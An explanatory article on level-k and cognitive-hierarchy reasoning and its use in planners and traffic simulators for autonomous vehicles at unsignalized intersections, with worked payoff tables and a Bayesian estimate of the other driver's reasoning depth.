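# Level-k reasoning in planning for interacting autonomous vehicles

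## Why vehicles must reason about each other, and what a reasoning depth is

Level-k reasoning is a model of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide at the same time. It assigns each participant a whole number, called its level or reasoning depth. A level-0 participant follows a simple rule that ignores what the others will choose. A level-1 participant takes the best action against level-0 opponents, a level-2 participant does the same against level-1 opponents, and so on. Economists developed the model in the 1990s to explain how people play laboratory games. Engineers have applied it to autonomous vehicles since about 2016. They first used it to fill traffic simulators with drivers who react to one another, and later used it in the planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's movements.

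The need for such a model is easiest to see at an unsignalized intersection, a crossing without traffic lights. Suppose cars A and B approach on different roads, equally far from the point where their paths cross, and no sign or rule of the road decides who goes first. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) calls this a space-sharing conflict, in which two or more road users evidently intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. Human drivers settle such conflicts by negotiation, and *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) lists creeping forward and hesitating among the signals that an autonomous vehicle has to interpret. Drivers do not always settle these conflicts well. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized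 Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the US almost 40% of traffic accidents are intersection-related, and almost 70% of the deaths in intersection accidents happen where there is no signal.

Car A's prediction of what car B will do can be reasonable and still wrong, because B is acting on its own prediction of A. Suppose both cars run the same planner, which extrapolates the other car's current motion. While both approach at a steady speed, each predicts that the other will keep coming, so both brake. A moment later, each detects the other slowing down, predicts that it will stop, and accelerates. Crosato and colleagues similarly criticise older planners for treating people on the road as moving obstacles, because people keep adapting their behaviour to the situation, including what the autonomous vehicle does.

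Predicting B's decision instead of its motion is not enough, because B's decision depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and the chain has no natural end. Tian and colleagues encounter this difficulty when they model a driver who picks the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over the next few steps, where the reward falls sharply if two vehicles overlap. They note that the problem "has not been well-defined yet", because the reward depends on the other vehicles' future actions, which have not been specified.

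### The two-car game

We can use game theory to model this situation as a game, which consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each car can either go or wait. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A collision gives each car a payoff of −10. A car gets 3 for passing first and 1 for letting the other car pass, since the road is then clear. If both wait, neither moves forward.

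A best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B goes, A's best response is to wait, which gives A 1 instead of −10. If B waits, A's best response is to go, which gives A 3 instead of 0. No single action is best in both cases, so A needs to predict what B will do.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Let u(a, b) be A's payoff when A does a and B does b. The pair (a, b) is an equilibrium if u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) for every other action a′ available to A, and the matching condition holds for B. The two-car game has two such equilibria, one where A goes and B waits and one where B goes and A waits. Either would settle the right of way well, but the cars are in identical positions and nothing in the definition favors one equilibrium over the other.

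In a third equilibrium, both cars randomize in the same way. Let p be the probability that B goes. A gets an average of −10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 13p by going and p by waiting. These are equal at p = 3/14, and if both cars go with that probability, neither can gain by changing. Both cars then go in about 5% of encounters, both wait in about 62%, and one passes while the other waits in only about 34%. Each car gets 0.21 on average, less than the 1 it would get by reliably giving way to a car that reliably went.

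An equilibrium also requires every player to act rationally on correct beliefs about the others, according to *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of the experimental literature by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012). Players can reach equilibrium through long experience with similar games. Without that experience, they must reach it by reasoning alone, and Crawford and colleagues doubt that people do so in any but simple games. Two drivers at a crossing fall somewhere between these cases, since they have experience with many crossings but probably not with each other.

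In level-k reasoning, each vehicle still chooses the best response to what it believes the others will do, but those beliefs need not be correct. The reasoning starts from a level-0 rule. In the rule that Tian and colleagues use for intersections, a level-0 vehicle plans as if all the others were standing still, so it behaves aggressively, as though everyone would yield to it. In the two-car game, level 0 therefore goes. Level 1 assumes that it faces level 0 and waits, level 2 assumes that it faces level 1 and goes, and higher levels continue to alternate in the same way. The definition is the same with many vehicles. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) define the level-k policy as the one that maximizes a player's utility when every other player follows the level-(k−1) policy. A level-k decision therefore takes a finite chain of best responses, one for each step up from level 0,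 which avoids circular reasoning.

### Where the levels came from

John Maynard Keynes described a similar idea in 1936, when he compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A competitor should pick the faces that others will pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tested a version of this contest in an experiment. Groups of 15 to 18 people each named a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to some fraction of the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks, then about $13. With a fraction of 2/3, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to say 0, because any positive average gives people a reason to go lower.

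Nobody guessed 0 in the first round, either in those sessions or when the fraction was 1/2. The average guess was about 37 for 2/3 and 27 for 1/2. Nagel's explanation starts from 50, the average of random guesses. Each step of reasoning multiplies the previous number by the fraction, so for 2/3 the first three steps give roughly 33, 22 and 15. Almost half of the guesses in these sessions fell near step 1 or step 2, and only 6 to 10% were at step 3 or beyond. If people had been playing the equilibrium with some random error, there would be little reason for their guesses to bunch at these values.

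Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson had been working on a similar idea with games written as payoff tables. According to Nagel, *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1994) found that some subjects reasoned one or two steps deep and others played the equilibrium. *On Players' Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995) then proposed five types of imperfectly rational player, which differ in how they model the other players and how well they find the best choice given that model. Crawford and colleagues credit the first level-k models jointly to Nagel and to Stahl and Wilson.

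In the model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, a level-k player expects to face a mix of all the lower levels, rather than only level k−1. The player knows the actual relative proportions of those levels but overlooks anyone at its own level or higher. Levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of reasoning steps, and an average of about 1.5 fits the data from many games. Camerer and colleagues made the change partly because the choices predicted by plain level-k reasoning can alternate between odd and even levels. They found this implausible in games where firms decide whether to enter a market of limited size. The two-car game is in effect a game of this kind, with room for only one entrant.

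These authors disagree about what a depth measures. Camerer and colleagues connect it with the limits of working memory and with overconfidence. They estimate greater depths in groups with analytical training, with an average of 3.7 steps among game theorists against 1.6 in a sample of American high-school students. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people stop early mainly because they expect others to stop early, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The result for game theorists fits either explanation, because people who play against game theorists have good reason to expect deep opponents. It is also unclear what level 0 represents. Crawford and colleagues report that estimates usually find few or no people at that level, and they treat it as something a level-1 player imagines, which need not match anyone real.

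### From the laboratory to simulated traffic

Köprülü and Yıldız describe studies that combined level-k reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour through trial, error and reward. Researchers first used this combination to model human operators in aerospace, and later to model drivers.

Researchers applied level-k reasoning to road traffic to help test autonomous vehicles. By one estimate, an autonomous vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as reliable as human drivers. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) argued that simulation should replace some of this road testing. A simulator is only useful for this if the other cars in it respond to what the tested car does. The group believed that nobody had modelled road traffic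 in this way before. They illustrate the levels with a driver who finds an obstacle in the road. A level-0 driver brakes hard without considering the car behind. A level-1 driver expects the follower to brake in that reflexive way, perhaps too late, and so changes lane instead.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Game Theory Based Approach for Evaluation and Testing*, by Li, Oyler and colleagues (December 2016), presented a simulator of a three-lane highway with level-k drivers. Level-0 drivers slowed down when the car ahead was close and getting closer; otherwise they held their speed, and they never changed lane. The researchers trained a level-1 driver in traffic made up of level-0 drivers, and a level-2 driver in traffic made up of level-1 drivers. They stopped at level 2 because experiments had rarely found people at higher levels. They then tested two driving algorithms in a mix of 10% level-0,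 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, based on an earlier laboratory study, with 1,000 runs of 200 seconds at each traffic density.

One of the algorithms planned as if every other car would keep its lane and speed. The other treated its own car as a leader and the two cars immediately behind as followers who would respond to it. Both had collisions, but the second had fewer. Li and colleagues suggest that it did better because it treated more of the surrounding cars as decision makers, though the algorithms also differed in other ways and some of the collisions were the fault of other cars. Their longer study, which used modified versions of both algorithms, gives a clearer comparison. In traffic with only level-0 drivers, who do not reason about others, neither algorithm ever let another car into its safety zone, so both would have passed a test in such traffic.

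Three years later, Tian and colleagues applied the approach to unsignalized intersections, using different levels to represent different driving styles. A level-0 driver passively keeps its lane on the highway but drives aggressively at the intersection, because the modeller chooses the level-0 rule. All higher levels are derived from that rule, so the same level can represent quite different behaviour in the two settings.

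### When two depths meet

The two-car game is small enough to list every pairing. The table runs to level 3, after which the pattern repeats.

| | B at level 0 (goes) | B at level 1 (waits) | B at level 2 (goes) | B at level 3 (waits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A at level 0 (goes)** | collision | A passes first | collision | A passes first |
| **A at level 1 (waits)** | B passes first | stall | B passes first | stall |
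| **A at level 2 (goes)** | collision | A passes first | collision | A passes first |
| **A at level 3 (waits)** | B passes first | stall | B passes first | stall |

An odd-level car and an even-level car coordinate, two odd-level cars stall, and two even-level cars collide. When a level-1 car meets a level-2 car, they reach one of the equilibria that they could not choose between by symmetry alone. They do this without communicating, even though only the level-2 car is right about its opponent's level. The level-1 car mistakes its opponent for level 0 but still predicts the correct action. Camerer and colleagues call this kind of play "pseudo-sequential" because the higher-level player acts as if it had already seen the other one move.

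The average outcome depends on the mix of levels on the road. If a share q of cars have even levels and cars meet at random, a fraction q² of encounters end in collision, (1 − q)² in a stall and 2q(1 − q) in an orderly pass. The next table compares four populations.

| Population | Collisions | Stalls | Orderly passes | Average payoff per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 5% | 62% | 34% | 0.21 |
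| Levels 1 and 2 in equal numbers | 25% | 25% | 50% | −1.50 |
| 10% level 0, 60% level 1, 30% level 2 | 16% | 36% | 48% | −0.64 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, 1.5 steps on average | 5% | 60% | 35% | 0.20 |

The equal mix of levels 1 and 2 resolves half of all encounters correctly, compared with a third for the mixed equilibrium. But it has more than five times as many collisions, and its average payoff is below 0, which is what two cars that never move would earn. The average payoff is negative for any population in which more than 2/7 of the cars have even levels. The third row, which uses the proportions from the highway simulator, also exceeds this threshold, although the highway study does not imply that drivers at a crossing would divide in the same way.

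Crawford and colleagues reach a more optimistic result for a closely related game, in which differing levels coordinate better than the mixed equilibrium under most plausible assumptions. Random pairing again allows a coordination rate of at most 50%. But both kinds of failure in their game have a payoff of 0, so a higher rate of coordination is better, whereas on the road one kind of failure is a delay and the other is a crash. The size of the penalty can even reverse the level-1 player's choice. In their game, a level-1 player claims the prize when facing a level-0 player who chooses at random. In the two-car game, a level-1 car facing a level-0 car that goes or waits with equal probability would expect −3.5 from going and 0.5 from waiting, so it would wait.

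The cognitive hierarchy in the last row is safer because its level-2 car is less certain which level it faces. With an average of 1.5 steps and a level 0 that always goes, the level-2 car assigns a 40% chance to facing level 0 and a 60% chance to facing level 1. Its expected payoff is −2.2 for going and 0.4 for waiting, so it waits, and the same calculation makes every higher level wait. Only the level-0 cars go, and they make up 22% of the population. This share is close to the mixed equilibrium's 3/14 partly by luck, since a different average would change it. The added caution also means that most encounters now end in a stall.

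A stall between two fixed depths would not clear up by itself. Real planners choose whole trajectories and revise them as the cars move, but two level-1 cars that revise by the same rule from the same positions will wait again. Two level-2 cars are in greater danger because each predicts with certainty that the other will stop. Köprülü and Yıldız identify this as the general weakness of fixed levels: a level-k driver among drivers who are not at level k−1 may misjudge their intentions and act in ways that harm both itself and them. If car A knew B's depth, it could avoid every collision and stall in the pairing table by reasoning exactly one level deeper. This works only while B's depth stays fixed. If B also tries to stay one level above A, each car's depth again depends on the other's, which is the circularity the levels were meant to remove.

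## From a reasoning depth to a trajectory

In the two-car game, each car could only go or wait. On the road, a car can also ease off, brake hard or speed up to clear the crossing early, so a level-k planner has to compare whole trajectories. It needs a model of how the car moves, a list of possible actions, a reward for ranking the outcomes, and a prediction of what the other cars will do, which the levels supply. The intersection model of Tian and colleagues combines these parts.

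The model describes each vehicle by its position (x, y), its speed v and its heading θ, which is the direction it points in. An action consists of an acceleration a and a turn rate ω. After a time step of length Δt, the new values are:

- x + v cos(θ) Δt and y + v sin(θ) Δt for the position
- v + a Δt for the speed
- θ + ω Δt for the heading

These equations leave out the forces on the tyres. Tian and colleagues tested the simplification by having an ordinary feedback controller steer a more detailed vehicle model along the resulting paths, and the detailed model followed them closely. In the simplified model, speeds stay between 0 and 5 m/s (18 km/h), and each time step lasts a quarter of a second. At each step the driver picks one of six actions: keep going, accelerate at 2.5 m/s², decelerate at 2.5 m/s², brake hard at 5 m/s², or turn left or right at 45 degrees per second.

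The reward at each step adds up six terms. A vehicle loses 1,000 points if the rectangle around it overlaps the rectangle around another vehicle, and 500 if it crosses the edge of the road. It loses 100 if it comes too close to another vehicle and 50 if it strays into the wrong lane. It also loses 5 points for every metre that separates it from its target, and gains 1 point for every metre per second of speed. Later steps count for less, so if r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, a plan of h steps has the total

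R = r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + … + λ^(h−1)r_h, with λ = 0.8.

Plans in this model are four steps long. Driving straight towards the target at top speed for all four steps scores about 56 points more than standing still, whereas a predicted collision subtracts at least 512 points, even at the last step. The planner will therefore never accept a predicted collision to save time. The penalty for coming too close also covers comfort, which has no separate term. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2020) includes a term for effort, which penalizes hard braking more than gentle braking and changing lane most of all.

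The vehicle carries out only the first action of the plan with the highest total, then observes where everyone has moved and plans again. This method, called receding-horizon planning, lets the vehicle correct a wrong prediction within a quarter of a second. The four steps cover only one second, which is just long enough to stop from top speed by braking hard. Other models use longer plans. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) uses five-second plans and renews them every second.

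### The recursion and its cost

Let R_i(p, q) be the total reward of vehicle i if it follows plan p while the other vehicles follow the plans q. The level-k plans come from two rules:

- Level 0: p_i(0) is the plan p that maximizes R_i(p, all others standing still).
- Level k, for k = 1, 2, …, K: p_i(k) is the plan p that maximizes R_i(p, the plans p_j(k−1) of all other vehicles j).

The planner first computes a level-0 plan for every vehicle. It then computes a level-1 plan for each vehicle, using the level-0 plans as predictions, and repeats this step up to the highest level K. Each step needs only plans already computed. A vehicle with depth 2 carries out the first action of its level-2 plan. *ReWAM* (2026), which builds the same hierarchy into a learned planner, says that finding a joint equilibrium would take too long for real-time driving.

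If each vehicle has m actions available at each of h steps, it has m^h possible plans at each level. For N vehicles and levels 0 to K, the planner scores N(K + 1)m^h plans in total. A joint planner that tried every combination of the vehicles' plans would have to score m^(Nh) combinations. The table compares the two counts for the six actions and four steps of Tian and colleagues, with levels 0 to 2.

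| Vehicles | Level-k plans to score | Joint combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,776 | 1.7 million |
| 4 | 15,552 | 2.8 trillion |
| 8 | 31,104 | 8 × 10²⁴ |

*Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei et al., 2020) cites this exponential growth as the reason some earlier planning methods are unlikely to work in very dense traffic. The level-k count grows linearly with the number of vehicles and levels, but only if the planner stores and reuses the plans from each level. Otherwise, a single level-k decision would require (N − 1)^k separate level-0 calculations. Scoring a plan also means checking it against all the other vehicles, so the number of collision checks grows roughly with the square of N.

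Looking further ahead still requires a lot of computation. Doubling the horizon from four steps to eight raises the number of plans for each vehicle at each level from 1,296 to about 1.7 million.

The two methods also solve different problems. A joint planner considers how all the vehicles could move together, while a level-k planner scores each plan against a single predicted future in which the other vehicles' plans are fixed. The level-k planner therefore cannot predict, for example, that creeping forward would make another car brake. It can account for the braking only after observing it, when it replans.

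### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, cars A and B approach a crossing on different roads, each at 4 m/s. The area that both need to cross begins 5 m ahead of each car and ends 15 m ahead, including a safety margin. Each car plans two one-second steps, and at each step it can accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake at 2 m/s². For simplicity, the speed changes instantly at the start of a step and stays constant for the rest of it.

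A plan earns 1 point for every metre travelled and loses 1 point for every step spent accelerating or braking. It loses 100 points for every step that ends with both cars in the shared area. Three actions over two steps give nine plans, and the table shows each plan's score at each level, with the best in bold.

| Plan | Position after 1 s and 2 s | Level 0 (other car stands still) | Level 1 (other car at 6 m, then 14 m) | Level 2 (other car at 2 m, then 4 m) |
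|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate, accelerate | 6 m, 14 m | **12** | −188 | **12** |
| accelerate, hold | 6 m, 12 m | 11 | −189 | 11 |
| accelerate, brake | 6 m, 10 m | 8 | −192 | 8 |
| hold, accelerate | 4 m, 10 m | 9 | −91 | 9 |
| hold, hold | 4 m, 8 m | 8 | −92 | 8 |
| hold, brake | 4 m, 6 m | 5 | −95 | 5 |
| brake, accelerate | 2 m, 6 m | 4 | −96 | 4 |
| brake, hold | 2 m, 4 m | 3 | **3** | 3 |
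| brake, brake | 2 m, 2 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At level 0, the car assumes that the other stands still outside the shared area, so it accelerates twice. At level 1, the car predicts that the other will do this and will be in the shared area at the end of both steps. Only two plans stay out of the area, and the better one is to brake and then hold. At level 2, the car predicts that the other will brake and stay out of the way, so it accelerates twice. The cars are in identical positions, so these plans apply to both.

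Now suppose A has depth 2 and B has depth 1. After one second, A is 6 m along its road and moving at 6 m/s, while B is at 2 m and moving at 2 m/s. Both plan again. B predicts that A will leave the shared area within the next two steps, so its best plan is to hold its speed for a second and then accelerate in behind A. A therefore goes first without B having to stop.

If both cars have depth 1, each brakes, predicts again that the other is about to accelerate, and slows further. After three seconds both are standing 1 m short of the shared area, and they stay there each time they replan. If both have depth 2, both are in the shared area after one second. More levels would not help, because the plans alternate as they did in the two-car game. Bouton and colleagues point out that a sequence of best responses like this one may never converge, but if it does, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

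Reasoning depth matters here only because the cars are competing for the same space. If B started 12 m further back, it could not reach the shared area within two seconds, and both cars would begin by accelerating at every level.

### How the level-0 rule shapes the higher levels

The level-0 rule in the worked example, which treats other vehicles as stationary obstacles, is common in this field. *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Hang and colleagues, 2023) also uses it for intersections. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sankar and Han, 2019) applies it to highway lane changes, and leaves out level 2 because a level-2 vehicle would behave much like a level-0 one.

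The rule makes a level-0 car assertive only while the other car is out of its way. If the other car has already entered the shared area, the level-0 car treats it as a stationary obstacle and has to stop short of it, even if the other car is about to leave.

Some models use constant speed instead. A level-0 vehicle may keep its own current speed, as in an example from the review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), or it may assume that the other vehicles will keep theirs and choose its best plan on that basis.

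Sarkar and Czarnecki consider two further rules. They prefer these to the random choices of some laboratory models because drivers are unlikely to pick actions at random. Let u(a, b) be a car's reward when it does a and the other cars do b. The best-case rule (maxmax) picks the action a with the largest value of max_b u(a, b), as if the others will do whatever is best for the car. The worst-case rule (maxmin) picks the action with the largest value of min_b u(a, b), as if they will do whatever is worst for it. Neither rule takes the other cars' rewards into account.

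Applied to the worked example, the five rules give the following plans.

| Level-0 rule | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others stand still | accelerate, accelerate | brake, hold | accelerate, accelerate |
| Keep own speed | hold, hold | brake, hold | accelerate, accelerate |
| Others keep their speed | brake, hold | accelerate, accelerate | brake, hold |
| Best case | accelerate, accelerate | brake, hold | accelerate, accelerate |
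| Worst case | brake, hold | accelerate, accelerate | brake, hold |

A level-1 car is cautious under three of these level-0 rules and assertive under the other two. Finding that most drivers are at level 1 therefore tells us little about how they drive unless we know which level-0 rule the study used. The table also shows that a safe level-0 rule does not guarantee a safe hierarchy. A worst-case level-0 car waits because the other car might enter. A level-1 car expects the other car to wait, so it accelerates, and two such level-1 cars would collide.

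Making level 0 less predictable can weaken this alternation. In Bouton and colleagues' merging model, each level-0 driver yields with its own probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A level-1 car trained among such drivers meets some who let it in and others who do not, so it cannot rely on either response.

Another option is to let a level-0 driver change its behaviour as the situation develops. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, doubt that human drivers would limit themselves to rules as simple as the best-case or worst-case rule. Their level-0 driver has a personal safety threshold and follows one of two rules. An accommodating driver waits whenever waiting meets its threshold, and otherwise proceeds. A non-accommodating driver proceeds whenever proceeding meets its threshold, and otherwise waits.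 The driver can switch rules, for instance after losing patience while waiting for a long line of oncoming cars to pass.

These rules still count as level 0 because the driver considers only its own safety and ignores what the other drivers want. A level-1 driver must now watch when the other car waits and when it proceeds, work out which safety thresholds are consistent with those choices, and respond to the actions that remain possible. The accommodating rule matched 82 to 92% of the turns in two sets of recorded traffic, compared with 33 to 44% for the best-case rule, but its adjustable threshold gave it an advantage.

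### Ways to find the best response

The recursion defines which plan to look for at each level, but not how to find it. When the list of actions and the horizon are both short, the planner can score every sequence, as in the worked example, and is guaranteed to find the best one. Tian and colleagues use this full enumeration for their 1,296 sequences.

A lattice planner uses smooth curves instead of sequences of fixed actions. Sarkar and Czarnecki sample a grid of end points and target speeds that a passenger car could reach within its limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), then join the points with smooth curves. Fang and colleagues express the car's position relative to the road, sample different planning times and steering angles, and fit a curve to each candidate. Their planner keeps the collision-free curve with the highest reward. If every candidate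 leads to a collision, it samples more widely, and the simulation stops if it still finds no collision-free curve. The designer of a lattice planner controls the amount of computation by choosing the number of samples, but the planner can miss a good trajectory that lies between them.

A planner that samples trajectories must also choose how many to predict for the other car. Predicting one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, takes the least computation. Sarkar and Czarnecki also test a version that adds extreme trajectories, bounded by the edges of the lane and the lowest and highest speeds that fit the manoeuvre. This takes more computation but covers drivers who turn unusually fast or wide.

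Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of action sequences one branch at a time and spends most of its simulations on the branches that look promising. It can stop when time runs out and return the best action found so far, which suits a car that has to act several times a second, though a short search may miss the best response. *A social-aware game-theoretic decision-making model* uses this search to solve a level-k model of left turns at unsignalized intersections. *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses tree search, and removes unsafe actions before the search evaluates them.

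The planner can also avoid searching while driving by using a policy trained in advance, which maps the traffic situation to an action. Albaba and Yildiz train one policy per level, each in traffic one level below it, as in the highway simulator of Li and colleagues. They use deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. Training takes about 20 hours per level, with up to 125 other cars on a simulated five-lane highway. There are almost 2 billion possible observations, even though the researchers sort distances and relative speeds into only three groups each.

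Bouton and colleagues needed only about an hour to train each level for their merging task. They trained each new level among a mixture of all the lower levels, which makes their model closer to the cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues than to plain level-k reasoning. They wanted to expose the learner to varied behaviour so that it would not depend on a single type of opponent.

Unlike the recursion with fixed plans, training also lets the learner discover how its own movements change those of the other cars, because the simulated cars run policies that respond to the situation at every step. It might learn, for example, that edging towards a gap makes a level-1 car open it. The drawback is that each level depends on the one below, so a designer who changes the level-0 rule has to retrain every policy above it.

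### A network of unsignalized intersections

Tian and colleagues wanted to simulate many cars on a whole road network, and repeating the full recursion for each car every quarter of a second would have been too slow. Reinforcement learning, which their group had used for highways, required too much computation for the much larger range of situations at intersections. They chose imitation learning, which trains a neural network to reproduce the decisions of an expert, in this case the exhaustive search.

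The simplest form of imitation learning collects the expert's decisions once and trains the network on them. A small error can then take the car into a situation that the expert never encountered, where the network has no example and may make a larger error. In one simulation, a car trained this way failed to steer around the central island of a roundabout. Tian and colleagues therefore used dataset aggregation (DAgger). They let the partly trained network drive, ran the search in the situations it reached, and added the correct action to the training data wherever the network and the search disagreed. They then retrained the network and repeated the process. The final network chose the same action as the search in 97.8% of test cases.

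They trained the network for three kinds of junction: a four-way crossing, a T-junction and a roundabout. They can join these into larger road systems. Each car follows the policy for the nearest junction and considers only the vehicles close to it. One example has 15 junctions and 30 cars, half of them at level 1 and half at level 2.

The simulations broadly reproduce the results of the two-car game. Level-1 and level-2 cars generally resolved their conflicts with each other, but three level-1 cars deadlocked at the T-junction, and three level-2 cars collided at each kind of junction. Tian and colleagues had chosen starting positions to show these failures, so they also ran 2,000 simulations from random positions for each combination. Many encounters between cars of the same level then ended well, because one car often had a clear lead. The success rate was lowest for a level-2 car among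 level-2 cars. It fell with more vehicles and was highest at the roundabout.

Collisions between level-2 cars would be a serious fault in a planner, but they are useful in a simulator built to test other planners. Tian and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple rule-based car that yields to any vehicle on a conflicting path within a set distance. They drove it through a model of four junctions in Los Angeles with 15 other cars, and scored each distance by the resulting collisions, deadlocks and average speed. Among level-1 cars, distances of 6 to 7.5 m worked well because the other cars almost always gave way. The same distances caused many collisions when some or all of the other cars were at level 2, so a developer who had tested only among cautious level-1 cars could have chosen an unsafe setting such as 7 m. Distances of 11.5 to 13 m worked well in all three kinds of traffic. At longer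 distances, the car yielded so often that it caused deadlocks.

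## Depth as a trait of the other driver, inferred while driving

Tian and colleagues simulated junctions in Los Angeles and found that a yielding distance that worked among level-1 cars caused collisions among level-2 cars. A planner with one setting for everybody will suit only some drivers. The research groups behind these early traffic simulators, at the University of Michigan and Bilkent University in Ankara, therefore came to treat depth as a trait of each driver. Albaba and Yildiz explicitly assume that different people reason at different levels. On this view, an autonomous car should estimate the other driver's depth and choose its best response to that driver.

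One reason to infer the other driver's level while driving is that a car that misjudges it can collide or stall, as in the two-car game. Planning for the worst the other driver could do is safer, but Li, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* that it makes the car too cautious, because other drivers have their own goals and are not trying to cause a crash.

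Drivers also reveal their depth by how they move. In the previous section's example, a level-1 car brakes in the first second, while a level-2 car accelerates. There are only two or three levels, and each one predicts what the driver will do in any situation, including those in which the autonomous car has not yet seen that driver. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* adds that because reasoning depth has a psychological meaning, engineers can use it to build specific kinds of driver into a simulator for testing.

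### Updating a belief about the other driver

The car's belief is a set of probabilities, one for each level the other driver might have. Li and colleagues' planner considers levels 1 and 2, the most common in laboratory games, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Every second, it compares the driver's latest action with what a driver at each level would have done, updates the probabilities, and plans again.

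The comparison needs a model of drivers who make mistakes. If level-1 drivers always took their single best action, one unexpected move would rule out level 1 for good. Li and colleagues therefore use a quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Let Q_k(u) be the total reward that a level-k driver expects after starting with action u. The probability of that action is

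P(u | level k) = exp(Q_k(u)) / Σ exp(Q_k(u′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions u′. An action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Bayes' rule then multiplies the old belief in each level by the probability of the observed action at that level, and divides by the total so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

In an illustrative example, a level-1 driver brakes with probability 0.6, holds speed with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.1. For a level-2 driver, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. In a real planner, these probabilities would change with the cars' positions and speeds. Car A starts by treating the two levels as equally likely for car B's driver, then observes car B hold its speed once and brake twice.

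| B's action | Level 1 | Level 2 | New belief in level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds speed | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.150 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.200 | 0.150 / 0.350 = 0.429 |
| brakes | 0.6 × 0.429 = 0.257 | 0.1 × 0.571 = 0.057 | 0.257 / 0.314 = 0.818 |
| brakes | 0.6 × 0.818 = 0.491 | 0.1 × 0.182 = 0.018 | 0.491 / 0.509 = 0.964 |

A now chooses the plan with the highest average reward, weighted by these beliefs. With the payoffs of the two-car game, suppose that B will wait if it is level 1 and go if it is level 2. If A's belief in level 1 is p, going earns 3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10 on average, and waiting earns 1 − p. Going is better once p exceeds 11/14, or about 0.79. A therefore waits after the first observation and goes after the second.

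Li and colleagues also limit risk by allowing the planner to choose only plans that keep a safe distance from the other car with a probability of at least 99%. In the example, after three observations, A still assigns a 3.6% probability to B being at level 2, so it would have to keep waiting. If B braked once more, the probability of level 1 would rise to 99.4% and A could go.

### Tests of the estimate

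Li and colleagues tested their planner in three simulated encounters with one human-driven car. At a four-way crossing, the autonomous car went ahead of a level-1 driver and gave way to a level-2 driver. In the second encounter, it overtook a slower car, with a penalty for time in the passing lane. The level-1 driver slowed to let it back in, while the level-2 driver kept it in the passing lane for longer. In the third, it had to merge within 80 metres, and did so ahead of the level-1 driver and behind the level-2 driver.

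These were demonstrations without failure rates. The simulated humans followed the same two models that the planner was choosing between, so its task was easier than judging a person.

A year earlier, Tian, Li and colleagues (2018) had tested a similar planner against people in *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*. That planner extended a two-car model of a four-way crossing from Li, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2018), *Game Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Interactions at Unsignalized Intersections*. Level-0 and level-2 drivers both tend to proceed in that model, so the roundabout study merges them into one assertive type and treats level 1 as the cautious type. The planner therefore estimates a driving style, and its estimate doesn't show whether an assertive driver has reasoned two steps ahead or not at all.

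The roundabout planner updates its belief by a simpler rule than Bayes' rule. One neural network checks whether the two types would act differently in the current situation, since the actions of a distant car may reveal nothing. If they would, a second network decides which type the driver's action fits. The belief in the assertive type, P, then changes to

0.4P + 0.6 if the action was assertive, or 0.4P if it was cautious.

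The planner predicts the actions of whichever type is more likely, and a third network picks the response. With these numbers, P is at least 0.6 after an assertive action and at most 0.4 after a cautious one, so the planner's prediction depends only on the latest informative action. The whole decision takes about 34 milliseconds on a laptop.

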